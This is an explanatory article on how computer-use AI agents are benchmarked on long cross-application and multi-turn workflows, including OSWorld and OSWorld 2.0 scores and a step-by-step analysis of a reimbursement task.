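# Why computer-use agents struggle with tasks that span applications and involve a user, and how to test them

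## Computer-use agents and the two kinds of task at issue

A computer-use agent is an AI model, and the software that runs it, that completes tasks by operating a computer's applications. It looks at the screen, clicks and types much as a person does, and many agents can also write and run code on the computer. People give these agents small chores, such as adding page numbers to a document, and increasingly whole pieces of work that require using an inbox, a web portal and several files before the result is usable.

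Computer-use agents do far better on short tasks than on long ones. In June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0*, a paper from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on an older test of short desktop tasks and 20.6% on new workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The new workflows are longer, but two other differences matter here because short tests mostly leave them out. Information in one application can determine what is right in another, and a user may supply or correct something after the work has begun. Tasks with these features are usually called "cross-application" and "multi-turn", respectively. Researchers use both terms loosely, so a score on either kind of task means little unless the reader knows which sense was intended.

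### How an agent operates a computer

The agent runs in a loop, and each round of the loop is called a step. The software around the model, called the harness, captures the screen and passes it to the model along with the user's instruction. The model reasons about this input and returns an action. The harness carries out the action, waits a moment for the interface to finish updating, and captures the screen again.

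The model can receive the screen as a picture or as text. The text version is usually the accessibility tree, a list of buttons, labels and fields that the operating system keeps for screen readers and similar tools. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested both and found problems with each. The raw tree of an Ubuntu desktop usually ran to over a million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text), so the researchers had to filter it into a table of names, texts, positions and sizes. A screenshot is compact, but the model has to work out from pixels where to click. The models of 2024 were bad at this. In a sample of 550 failed runs, more than three quarters contained clicks that missed their target.

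In the simplest harness, the model returns a line of Python that clicks at a given coordinate, types text or presses a key combination. Xie and colleagues added three special actions: WAIT, DONE (the agent judges the task finished) and FAIL (the agent judges it impossible). The loop ends when the agent returns DONE or FAIL, or when it reaches the step limit.

Later harnesses give the model more ways to act. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) pairs mouse-and-keyboard actions with a command-line role that runs shell commands on the same machine. Others let the model send several actions in one step, which makes step counts misleading. In the *OSWorld 2.0* runs, Opus 4.8 averaged about 190 steps per task when it could take only one action per step. With batching, it averaged 103 steps but took about 480 actions.

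Xie and colleagues model the interaction between agent and computer as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step $t$ the machine is in state $s_t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$, and its action $a_t$ moves the machine to a new state $s_{t+1}$. Partial observability is the important feature for long tasks. The state includes every unread email, every closed file and every spreadsheet row below the visible area, while the observation is more or less the front window. The agent has to find the rest and keep track of it. In the 2024 experiments the harness gave the model only its three most recent observations and actions, so a figure seen four steps earlier was lost unless the agent had recorded it somewhere.

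### What a test consists of

Nearly all later desktop tests derive from the original OSWorld of April 2024, whose design shows the parts of such a test. In one of its tasks, a user wants to delete any tracking data that Amazon may have saved in the browser.

The *starting state* is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset from a snapshot, with the files and open windows the task needs. Many tasks begin partway through some work, with a document already open, because that is when people ask for help. The *instruction* is the user's request in plain language. The *step budget* limits the agent, here to 15 steps and 30 minutes. The *evaluator* is a script that inspects the machine afterwards. For the Amazon task, it reads the virtual machine's cookie data and checks that Amazon's cookies are gone.

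The evaluator checks only the end result. Epoch AI, a research institute that reviewed the benchmark task by task, points out that an agent loses no credit for reaching the right state in an unexpected way, such as by running a script where a person would have used menus.

The benchmark had 369 tasks, covering a browser, an email client, an office suite, a code editor, an image editor, a media player and the operating system itself. Of these, 268 stayed within one application and 101 involved several. Thirty were impossible by design, usually because the instruction asked for a feature that does not exist, and the correct answer to those was FAIL. Nine computer science students wrote the tasks in about three months, using 134 different evaluation functions.

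Xie and colleagues then gave the tasks to computer science students who had not seen them or the software before. The students completed 72.36%, with a median time of 112 seconds. The best agent, GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree, completed 12.24%. The students did as well on tasks with several applications (about 73%) as on the rest, but one GPT-4V agent completed 13.7% of single-application tasks and only 6.6% of those with several. This gap may reflect a specific weakness in crossing between programs, but tasks with several applications also tend to need more steps, and every task had the same cap of 15 steps.

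The human figure was never a suitable end goal for agents, though it has often been used as one. Epoch AI suspects that the students failed tasks because of a mix of vague instructions, broken tasks and boredom. Agents have since passed the human figure, with Opus 4.8 scoring 83.5%. The tasks are also short. By a count that Epoch AI cites, the median task needs six clicks, keystrokes or text entries, and only about 5% need more than 50.

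A test's starting state, instruction and evaluator can each have errors. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, July 2025) describes how about ten people spent two months fixing some 300 reported problems in OSWorld. One starting state placed the cursor by pressing the down arrow eight times, which failed whenever the word processor had not finished loading. One instruction asked for a purple background without specifying the shade. One evaluator had to be changed so that, when a user wants two paragraphs double-spaced, the blank line between them can keep its original spacing. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of tasks still had serious errors after the repair, a rate it considers normal for AI benchmarks. Many scores also refer to 361 tasks rather than 369, because XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* project page allows testers to drop eight tasks that depend on Google Drive.

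### Cross-application tasks

Counting programs is a poor way to define a cross-application task, because the work in one program may not depend on the work in another. Suppose a user asks an agent to empty the downloads folder and then enlarge the title on a slide. That takes two programs, but the agent needs nothing from one to work in the other, and a mistake on the slide doesn't affect the folder. If the agent must instead copy a total from an email into a spreadsheet used to decide whether a payment goes out, one misread digit can cause the wrong payment, however well the agent handles the spreadsheet.

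Only the payment job is a cross-application task in the sense used here, because the work in one application needs something that the agent found or made in another. The test is whether changing a fact at its source would change the correct result at the destination. A different total in the email would change the correct spreadsheet, but no change to the downloads folder would change the correct slide.

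Several benchmarks have similar rules for tasks that span applications. At the hardest of its four levels, *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires that actions in one application supply context or information for later operations in another. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* were meant to have "real information dependencies", and its designers rejected those that merely string unrelated subtasks together. Many of the task ideas they got from a language model were of this kind.

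*JarvisGUI* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) formalizes the rule for workflows that move between a phone and desktop computers. It represents a workflow as a directed graph. Each node is a subtask with typed inputs and outputs, and an edge from $u$ to $v$ means that $v$ uses the output of $u$ as an input. Two unrelated chores would be two nodes with no edge between them. The types limit which outputs can go into which inputs. For example, a spreadsheet can go into an input that accepts any file, but an arbitrary file can't go into an input that requires a spreadsheet. The workflow succeeds only if every subtask passes its own check.

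Chen and colleagues also measured how dependencies affect performance. They built 50 cross-device workflows with dependencies and 50 without, and ran them with a larger model for planning and, in turn, each of six small open models for locating where to click. The agents finished 24% to 29% of subtasks in the workflows without dependencies and 7% to 11% in those with them. These systems are weak by late-2026 standards, and the comparison is imperfect because passing a file from one device to another adds subtasks. Still, the gap is large, and counting devices or programs would not have revealed it.

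*Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a task as cross-application only if information makes a round trip. Something visible in application A must shape the work in B, and the result in B must then change what the agent does back in A. The payment example would not count unless the agent returns to the email, perhaps to tell the sender what it decided. Requiring a round trip makes for a harder test of memory, but it would exclude a lot of ordinary office work. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a set of 181 Windows tasks, repeatedly pairs spreadsheets with email and documents with email, and describes these pairs as common pipelines from data to communication. Most such jobs could well go one way only. The definition here requires only a single dependency.

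*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a study of agents that work in parallel, suggests another way to tell the difference. It separates tasks whose parts share no state, which several workers can do at the same time without communicating, from tasks with a dependency chain that forces the work into sequence. If two people could each do half of a job without communicating, it is not a cross-application task.

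Defining the task by information also has a practical advantage, because the number of applications depends on who counts them and on the route the agent takes. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 64.8% of tasks need two or more applications or services, judging by the instruction and set-up, but the share rises to 75.9% when the count includes programs that agents opened along the way. An agent that edits the spreadsheet file with a Python script may never open the spreadsheet program, but it still has to get the total from the email into the right cell.

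### Three meanings of "multi-turn"

"Turn" comes from conversation, and research on agents has stretched the word to cover at least three things.

"Multi-turn" often means many agent steps. *OSWorld 2.0* counts a turn each time the agent observes the machine and acts on it, so hundreds of turns can pass without a word from the user. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 turns per task when taking one action at a time, but only six of the 108 tasks are tagged as situations where the agent should consult the user.

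"Multi-turn" can also mean that the user sends the agent several messages. Both usages have existed for years. Xie and colleagues cite two 2024 works that use the term differently in their titles. AgentBoard has "multi-turn LLM agents" in its title and is about agents taking many steps, while WebLINX has "multi-turn dialogue" and is about a person talking an agent through a website.

The remaining sense is work spread over several sessions. For example, an agent starts a report on Monday, the harness shuts down, and the agent resumes on Thursday without Monday's screenshots in its context.

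From here on, unless the text says otherwise, a *multi-turn* task is one whose goal or missing details emerge over several user messages, and a *step* is one of the agent's own rounds. Work over several sessions also requires the agent to keep track of what the user has settled, but a task can be multi-turn without spanning several sessions, and the reverse. For example, a user can change their mind five times in ten minutes, and a nightly job can run for a month without a message from anyone.

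*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a desktop benchmark for creative and engineering software, defines a task as $\tau = (s_0, u_0, \Phi, \mathcal{E}, R)$. Four of these are familiar from OSWorld: the starting state $s_0$, the first instruction $u_0$, the desktop environment $\mathcal{E}$ and the evaluator $R$. The new part is $\Phi$, a sequence of phases, each of which pairs a further user message with a trigger that determines when it arrives. A message can come because the agent asked a question, because a set number of steps has passed (the user interrupts), or because the agent has announced that it is done (the user looks at the result and wants something changed). The agent asks questions through an ASK action, which is available alongside DONE and FAIL. In an ordinary desktop test $\Phi$ is empty, and all the instructions come at the start. The 152 interactive tasks in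 *DeskCraft* contain 403 phase messages in all, delivered by a language model playing the user.

A user turn comes to the agent directly. An email from a third party that arrives while the agent is working changes the state of the machine, and the agent will find it only if it checks. Such an email is not a user turn, even if it changes what the agent should do.

### A request with both features

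A manager writes to an agent, "Please get the caterer's invoice ready to pay." The invoice, a PDF sent by email, is for €1,840. In a later email the caterer offers to take off €230 for a cancelled lunch, but sends no new PDF. The payments spreadsheet flags anything above €1,750 for a second signature. The agent can find all of this on its own, but not whether the manager accepted the offer, so it asks. The manager replies that €1,610 is right, and adds that the cost belongs under training rather than events.

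The task is cross-application because the agent has to carry the amount from the emails to the spreadsheet, where it determines whether a second person has to sign. It is multi-turn because the manager's decision and the correct budget were not on the computer until the reply came. An agent that copied the PDF without asking the question would have left a neat, complete row in the spreadsheet with the wrong amount, the wrong budget and an unnecessary request for a signature.

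The reimbursement task in *OSWorld 2.0* is the same kind of request on a larger scale. The agent follows a guideline document to fill in an old expenses portal, matches receipts in an inbox to charges at a bank, and finds the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

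## How agents score on long workflows

Researchers turned to workflows like the reimbursement claim in 2026 because agents had almost run out of short tasks to fail.

### How the short tasks ran out

When XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, the best system, CoACT-1, completed 60.76% of the tasks, still well short of the students' 72%. CoACT-1 was an agentic framework, a harness that coordinates one or more models and often lets them run code. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model working without a framework, completed 43.9%.

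Developers had been running the benchmark on their own machines, and according to XLANG Lab some had changed the tasks to get higher scores. The lab therefore offered to run agents itself and publish the results as verified. Yutori, a company that builds its own agents, keeps a dated copy of these results in its *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% in October 2025. In December, Agent S3, from the company Simular, about matched the students with 72.6%, but it made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same in March 2026 with one attempt. By August 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0%. The highest score, 90.2%, is from an Intelligence Indeed agent that can run code. Fable 5 had no separate tool for running code in its run.

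The scores developers report are fairly close to the verified ones. R&D World (2026) listed Fable 5 at 85.0% in a June table of lab-reported scores.

Some of the rise in scores since 2024 comes from longer runs. The original experiments allowed 15 steps, and most recent entries allow 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of tasks with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Small gaps between entries also mean little, because most entries are based on a single run. One version of Agent S3 was run ten times, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 5 in August was 2.6 points, or about nine tasks.

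Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of tasks have serious errors, which would put the ceiling for an honest agent at roughly 90%. The ceiling is only rough because some of the errors help the agent. One task asks for a spreadsheet to be zoomed out "a little bit", and the evaluator accepts any smaller zoom level, including one too small to read.

A score near the ceiling shows that a model can do simple, realistic chores in Linux with common open-source programs. It is weaker evidence of skill at clicking and typing, because Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal and that a script can replace much of the interface work in another 30%. Many tasks also require the agent to guess what the instruction means. One asks it to align "the first textbox" on a slide, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed on whether that was clear enough to be fair.

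Grading agents on intermediate steps gives a somewhat lower figure. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and had language models judge whether agents met them, using over 67,000 human annotations as the standard. Opus 5 scored 75.7% there, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. I would not read much into the gap, since an agent can skip a subgoal and still get the right result.

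Top models have also saturated tests of short office work in a browser, scoring 98% on 52 tasks in Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). Mengqi Yuan, lead author of *OSWorld 2.0*, said it was built because the original OSWorld was saturated. The original also told agents to do their best without asking questions, so it couldn't measure how they deal with a user.

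### The launch results of OSWorld 2.0

The new benchmark came out in June 2026 with 108 tasks. Its median task takes roughly 48 times as long as the old one's, and about 70% of the tasks take a skilled person more than an hour. Each task involves 2.44 applications or services on average, compared with 1.35 in the first version. Research, education and creative production account for over 40% of the tasks, and the rest include engineering, finance and personal paperwork, such as a student visa form.

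Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* have about 27 checkpoints on average. Each checkpoint is a checkable condition on the final result. *Binary completion* is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The *partial score* is the average share of checkpoint credit that an agent earns per task. An agent that fills in a claim correctly but attaches the wrong receipt would earn most of the partial credit and no binary credit.

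The launch runs allowed 500 steps and used each model's highest reasoning setting, except that Qwen 3.7-Plus ran without extended reasoning.

| Model | Actions per step | Binary completion | Partial score | Approximate cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
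| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | one | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi 2.6 | one | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | one | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

Opus 4.8 finished about 22 of the 108 tasks. Dividing its cost per task by its completion rate gives about $350 for each finished workflow, which is more than most people earn in the roughly hour and a half that the median task takes. The same calculation gives about $196 for GPT-5.5 and $52 for MiniMax M3. The true cost would be higher, because someone would still have to check which attempts had worked.

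Partial scores are much higher than completion rates, and more steps tend to widen the gap. On the leaderboard that the data company Snorkel AI keeps for *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, had a partial score of 39.8% after 300 steps and 49.1% after 500. Its binary completion rate rose from 13.0% to 13.9%, or one more task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Completion also fell towards zero on the longest workflows, even where agents earned substantial partial credit.

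An average partial score can also hide how uneven the results are. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score in the launch table, but in a separate analysis of one run per model, GPT-5.5 earned no credit on 19% of tasks and Opus 4.7 earned none on 31%.

### Scores since June

By September 2026 the best reported completion rate had doubled. In the system card released with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 41.7% binary completion and a 77.9% partial score, averaged over five runs. Yuan put the model's completion "above 45%" in a talk within a day of its release, but Anthropic's written figure is the better one to use. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, ranks Claude Opus 5 first on its leaderboard with 44.3% binary completion and a 77.7% partial score, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 39.3% and 69.6%.

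Costs have also fallen. Simular, another partner in the benchmark, reported that its agent Sai completed 28.25% of tasks at $15.70 per attempt, according to Steel.dev, a website that tracks AI benchmarks. That is about $56 per completed task, less than a sixth of the figure for Opus 4.8 at launch.

The newest scores were released with Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). They are partial scores on an "offline set" of tasks from OSWorld 2.1. The comparison table on the model's product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists Fable 5.2 at 89.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.2%, Fable 5.1 at 83.5%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 79.5%. The page doesn't include binary completion scores or a description of what changed between versions 2.0 and 2.1.

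The 89.3% score is not comparable with June's 20.6%, and it doesn't show that agents will soon do as well on long workflows as on short ones. Fable 5.1's score rose from 77.9% to 83.5% between the two tests, though the model had not changed. Binary completion is also hard to guess from a partial score. Among published OSWorld 2.0 results with partial scores between 73% and 78%, completion ranges from 28% to 44%.

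Steel.dev lists a partial score of 69.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0. On the same tasks, GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol, the latest OpenAI model with an OSWorld score in these tables, scores 70.5%. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra does not appear in them, but it leads Agents' Last Exam V1.1, a test of long professional work, on Snorkel AI's site, with a 47.5% pass rate against 46.9% for Fable 5.2. That test is a weaker measure of how well agents operate a screen, because graphical software was the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks in its original version.

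### Five scores for one model

Claude Opus 5 has at least five published results on OSWorld 2.0 at or near its best settings. The first and third rows below come from Steel.dev's notes, which give only a partial score for each.

| Source of the result | Test conditions | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at the launch of Opus 5 | five-run average | – | 70.6% |
| Anthropic, September re-run | August tasks with later fixes | 39.6% | 75.4% |
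| OpenAI comparison table | offline subset | – | 70.2% |
| Snorkel AI | maximum effort, batched | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Snorkel AI | maximum effort, batched | 44.3% | 77.7% |

The last two rows have the same label on Snorkel AI's leaderboard but differ by 13 points in binary completion. All five effort settings of Opus 5 appear there twice, so the two rows probably come from separate full sets of runs. The two sets may use different releases of the benchmark, but the leaderboard has no note on this.

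Scores depend heavily on which release of the benchmark is used. XLANG Lab issued one version of the tasks on June 24 and another on August 8, with changes to both the tasks and the grading. Anthropic's September runs used the August version, later corrections by the benchmark's developers, and further fixes to set-up and grading scripts that Anthropic had reported to them. Claude Fable 5's partial score rose from 66.1% in Anthropic's earlier figure to 72.9% in the September runs. That 6.8-point gain is larger than the 5-point gap between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, on identical files. Anthropic warns that the new results are not directly comparable with those on earlier releases.

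A score that rises after such fixes is not necessarily inflated. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. Most of the errors came from evaluators that rejected valid work, and the rest came from broken tasks. Wrong rejections especially affect binary completion scores on long tasks, because one failed checkpoint fails the whole task. If each of 27 checkpoints wrongly rejected good work 1% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect agent would pass only about 76% of tasks.

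OpenAI and Google reported their OSWorld 2.0 scores on the offline subset of the August release, presumably the tasks that need no live web access. Converting those to scores on all 108 tasks would require the models' results on the remaining tasks.

The runs also used different graders and harnesses. The June runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the conditions that a script can't check, while Anthropic's later runs used Claude Opus 4.8. Model judges account for only 11.53% of the total credit, so changing the judge can't affect the partial score much, but a single judged checkpoint can decide whether a task counts as complete. Google used its own harness, which shortens the record of earlier steps when it grows too long, and reported the best of three runs, while Anthropic reported the average of five. OpenAI's runs simulated the delays a user would experience. Anthropic also ran Fable 5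 and Fable 5.1 with their safety filters on, and gave them zero on any OSWorld task where the filters intervened.

The ranking of models can change with the metric. Steel.dev and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) rank models by partial score, while Epoch AI charts binary completion. Steel.dev reasonably argues that partial scores separate systems better when few tasks are complete. By the figures each company reported, Simular's Sai is ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 on partial score (73.0% to 66.9%) but behind it on completion (28.25% to 32.0%). The order can also change between effort settings of the same model. In one pair of Snorkel AI's runs, Opus 5 had a higher partial score at the more expensive "xhigh" setting than at "high" (73.1% to 68.9%) but completed fewer tasks (33.3% to 36.9%).

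Binary completion matters more to someone who wants the work done, though it counts trivial and disastrous mistakes as the same failure. Partial scores are more useful for seeing whether a new model gets further than the last one, but reported alone, they don't show how often the user could have accepted the result without changes.

No central record settles these differences. Yutori noted in September that the benchmark's official leaderboard had not changed since June 25, so most later results come from the companies that sell the models or from partners in the benchmark. Yutori's list includes its own agent, Navigator n2.

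Scores are safest to compare when one tester measured them on one set of files. In Anthropic's September runs, Fable 5 scored 36.1% binary completion, Opus 5 scored 39.6% and Fable 5.1 scored 41.7%. One task is worth 0.9 points, so Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 is about two tasks. The improvement since Opus 4.8 is much larger. In Anthropic's comparison table at the launch of Opus 5, Opus 4.8 scored 55.7% partial completion, close to the 54.8% that the benchmark's developers had measured, and Opus 5 scored 70.6%. So agents got considerably better over the summer of 2026, and later changes to the test raised the published scores further.

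### Business software

SaaS-Bench, a separate benchmark from May 2026, shows the same gap between short and long work as OSWorld 2.0. It covers software as a service, the programs that companies rent and use through a browser. Its developers set up 23 such systems on their own servers, in six professional domains, and wrote 106 tasks that need long runs and often more than one system. Some tasks involve images as well as text. As in OSWorld 2.0, weighted checkpoints give both a strict completion rate and a measure of partial progress.

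The strongest model completed fewer than 4% of the tasks, or four at most. Its developers attribute the failures to weaknesses in planning, tracking the state of the work, carrying context between applications and recovering from errors. Much the same weaknesses appeared in OSWorld 2.0.

The 4% on SaaS-Bench is lower than any leading model's score on OSWorld 2.0, but the two tests have different tasks, checkpoints and harnesses, so the difference doesn't establish that business software is harder. The SaaS-Bench result also came before the best completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 doubled between June and September.

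More recent results on business workflows come from tests that bypass the screen. In AutomationBench, made by the automation company Zapier, an agent works in a simulated company with 47 applications by sending requests to their programming interfaces. Each task is pass or fail. In Anthropic's November table, Fable 5.1 passed 31.4% of the tasks, Fable 5.2 passed 51.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 53.9%. Although the agents didn't have to read windows or find buttons, the best of them failed nearly half of the tasks.

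## Carrying information from one application to another

An agent that works across applications has to carry facts from one to another, whether it uses the screen or programming interfaces. It must find each fact, retain it while working elsewhere, reconcile it with other sources, and write it correctly into the next application.

Any of the four failures can produce the same wrong result. Suppose the agent handling the caterer's invoice leaves €1,840 in the payments spreadsheet instead of €1,610. It may never have opened the later email with the discount. It may have read the email but forgotten the €230 discount by the time it reached the spreadsheet. It may have had both figures and chosen the one in the PDF. Or it may have typed €1,610 and closed the file without saving. An evaluator that checks only the finished spreadsheet can't distinguish these failures, so researchers have to go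 through the agent's run step by step.

### How each stage fails

Finding a fact is hard when the instruction doesn't say where it is. In Task 035 of *OSWorld 2.0*, an accountant's agent fills in purchase orders from rules and exceptions that a manager posts in a team chat. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in good order but missed the late approval of one colleague's Salesforce request. An agent can also open the right page but read the wrong number, as can happen on a receipt with subtotals.

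An agent can lose access to a fact after reading it in the source application and before using it in the destination. The newest evidence comes from *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a November benchmark that covers desktops, phones and the web. The most frequent errors it lists include losing copied information between applications and forgetting a file the agent was supposed to produce.

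Reconciling means deciding what is true when sources overlap or conflict. GPT-5.5 did this well in an *OSWorld 2.0* calendar task. It compared a schedule of student project defenses from email attachments with an existing calendar, added the defenses, and deleted only the personal events that clashed with them. Agents typically fail by acting on an outdated message or by applying a rule to only the first few rows of a table.

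An agent can have the right value and still make a mistake when writing it to an application. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below it. Shen and colleagues describe an agent that submitted the same bank transfer twice. Another agent ended with five confirmed travel bookings, but one was a duplicate and a booking the user wanted was missing, so counting the confirmations would not have exposed the mistake.

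Agents very often produce results that look right but are not exact. *OSWorld 2.0* used GPT-5.5 to label the behavior in each run, and people verified the labels. In 92 of GPT-5.5's own 108 runs and 91 of Opus 4.7's, the final state was plausible or partly complete but had wrong values, items, formatting or files. These labels describe only the final state, and the cause could lie in any of the earlier stages.

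### The reimbursement claim, step by step

The reimbursement claim, Task 008 of *OSWorld 2.0*, shows how far apart the stages can be. The user attended the NeurIPS 2025 conference and gave a talk at Stanford, and wants the registration, flights and hotels reimbursed. The instruction points to an email inbox, a bank account, some files on the desktop and an earlier claim, but contains none of the figures.

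The benchmark's developers published the main steps of a 493-step run across five applications. The run is probably Opus 4.7's, because they describe that model's attempt in similar terms.

The agent begins in the policy document, which is already open in a word processor. At step 9 it reaches the account codes, which are 10120 for conference airfare and 10148 for the subsistence allowance. The same part of the document explains which attachments the claim needs. A model can't work out such codes from general knowledge, so it has to read and retain them.

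At step 10 the agent moves to the inbox, which holds messages from the conference and from Stanford, two airline itineraries and two Airbnb receipts. It opens the San Diego receipt at step 97 and finds three nights for $1,230.62. Five steps later it opens the receipt for four nights in Menlo Park, near Stanford. This one lists $1,846.00 for the nights, $260.61 for service and $247.38 for taxes before the total of $2,353.99. The agent could easily mistake the $1,846.00 for the price of the stay, but only the total will match the bank's record.

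The employee number and cost center aren't in any email. At step 139 the agent finds them in the earlier claim, in the same expenses portal it will later use for the new one. It doesn't open the bank account until step 249, when it filters the transactions by travel and gets four charges, two for flights and two for accommodation. It then has to compare these charges with receipts it read about 150 steps earlier.

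At step 274 the agent writes and runs a Python script that turns screenshots from earlier steps into three attachments, covering the purpose of the trip, the transport and the accommodation. It starts on the new claim form at step 290. The claim is in Hong Kong dollars, but the Airbnb receipts are in US dollars. The agent fills in five expense lines, chooses an approver, uploads the attachments and submits the claim at step 492.

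| Fact | Where the agent read it | Where it had to go | Steps between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account codes | Policy document, step 9 | Claim form, from step 290 | At least 281 |
| Total for Menlo Park | Email receipt, step 102 | Check against the bank, step 249 | 147 |
| Cost center | Earlier claim, step 139 | Claim form, step 290 | 151 |
| Evidence of the stays | Email receipts, steps 97 and 102 | Attachments, step 274 | 172 to 177 |

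The claim scored 0.76 out of 1 because the submitted version had the wrong location for a per diem and a few images were missing from the attachments.

A per diem is a fixed daily allowance, and its rate usually depends on where the traveler stays. This trip had two destinations, and the receipts showing which nights were spent in each place had been off the screen for almost 200 steps when the agent began the form. *OSWorld 2.0* counts this task among the cases where early information disappears, but its commentary on the run also mentions the difficulty of reading precise policy rules. Only selected steps of the run are published, so the agent may have gone wrong on the per diem either because it lost the receipt details or because it never found the right rule.

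The missing images are a slightly different kind of loss. A script can put a receipt into a document only if the receipt has been saved as a file. An agent that opened an email, noted the amount and moved on could fill in the form but would have no receipt to attach. To avoid this, it has to remember the upload rule from step 9 while it reads the inbox, long before it builds any attachment.

### Why early details disappear

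A model can see its earlier steps only through what the harness puts in its input, called the context. The context has a limited size, and screenshots take up a lot of it. Over hundreds of steps, harnesses usually drop old screenshots or replace the early part of the record with a summary. After that, a number from an early screenshot stays in the context only if the model wrote it down or the summary includes it.

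*OSWorld 2.0* traces many late failures to this. Agents often keep the state of the task only in compressed reasoning, so early information is gone by the time they produce the final document. Summaries tend to preserve what the agent did better than the details it found. For example, "Checked the Menlo Park receipt against the policy" accurately describes step 102 but omits the figure $2,353.99. An agent with only that sentence can reopen the receipt, which takes extra steps, or enter a figure that seems right.

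Some harnesses still keep as little history as the original OSWorld harness did. Shen and colleagues gave each model only the current screenshot and its three most recent steps, so it had to keep restating any value it would need later.

The planning model in JarvisGUI, the benchmark of workflows across phones and computers, received even less information from earlier steps. At every step it wrote a description of the screens and a one-sentence plan, but the harness passed on only the plans and any error messages. A file path the model had read on the screen was lost unless it included the path in its plan.

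Chen and colleagues show a failure that fits this design closely. The agent had to create a text file on an Ubuntu computer, compare it with another file, save the differences, send them to a phone, edit them there and send them back. It finished the first two parts. At step 10 it planned to upload the file of differences to a shared server through the browser, and it clicked the Chrome icon. At step 11 it went to the phone to open the file, as if the transfer had taken place. For step 10, the history contained only the intention to upload, which is easy to mistake for a completed upload.

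Chen and colleagues classify failures by what the agent did and don't try to assign a single cause, because different causes can produce the same actions. An agent that switches devices too early, for example, may have lost the file path, clicked the wrong thing or misread the upload page. The claim that compressed context caused the losses in Task 008 calls for the same caution. Compression can cause such losses, since a model can't use a number that is no longer in its input, but published traces rarely show how often it does.

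### What notes outside the context could change

The obvious remedy is for the agent to write facts down somewhere the harness doesn't trim, most simply in a text file on the same computer. A structured version would have one row per fact, with the exact value, its source, its destination and whether the agent has checked it. For the Menlo Park stay, the row would hold $2,353.99, the name of the email, the expense line and "not yet checked against the bank". At step 249 the agent could read this row instead of relying on a summary of step 102.

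A record like this would help most with holding. It would also help with reconciling, because two rows with different values for the same fact make the conflict easy to see. It would help much less with the other stages. An agent that misreads a subtotal as the total will save the wrong number. Notes also become outdated when a new message changes the task, and they help only if the agent checks them before submitting.

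The direct test would be to run one model on the same long tasks with and without such a record. Shen and colleagues provide indirect evidence. With only three steps of history, Claude Opus 5.5 finished 10 of 12 workflows between a phone and a desktop, each with a limit of 300 to 650 steps. In these workflows, the agent writes a note on the phone, builds a document from it on the desktop and sends results back, so most of the important facts are in files that it can reopen. This suggests that a long memory matters less when the task itself produces a written record. It isn't proof, because GPT-6 Astra finished seven with the same history window and files.

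JarvisGUI offers weaker evidence in the same direction. Chen and colleagues replaced the planning model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, with the stronger Kimi K2.6 and kept the rest of the system the same. Success on dependent workflows within one device rose from 16% to 22%, but on dependent workflows across devices it stayed at 2%, or one task in 50. The limited history given to both planners may explain the lack of improvement across devices, but problems with file transfer or clicking could equally be the cause.

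### Which challenges stop agents

Better notes would matter a great deal if most failures came from losing facts, and much less if agents mostly never found them. The developers of *OSWorld 2.0* looked into this by tagging each task with the challenges it contains and then checking whether those challenges were what stopped the agent. There are ten tags and a task can have several. The most common is cross-source reasoning, which means combining facts from independent places such as emails, records and websites, and 46 of the 108 tasks have it. Three others matter especially for carrying information:

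- Implicit-state inference (43 tasks) covers facts that the instruction doesn't state and that have no single obvious source, such as the employee number in an old claim.
- Multi-item state tracking (43 tasks) covers long lists in which every row or record has to stay correct.
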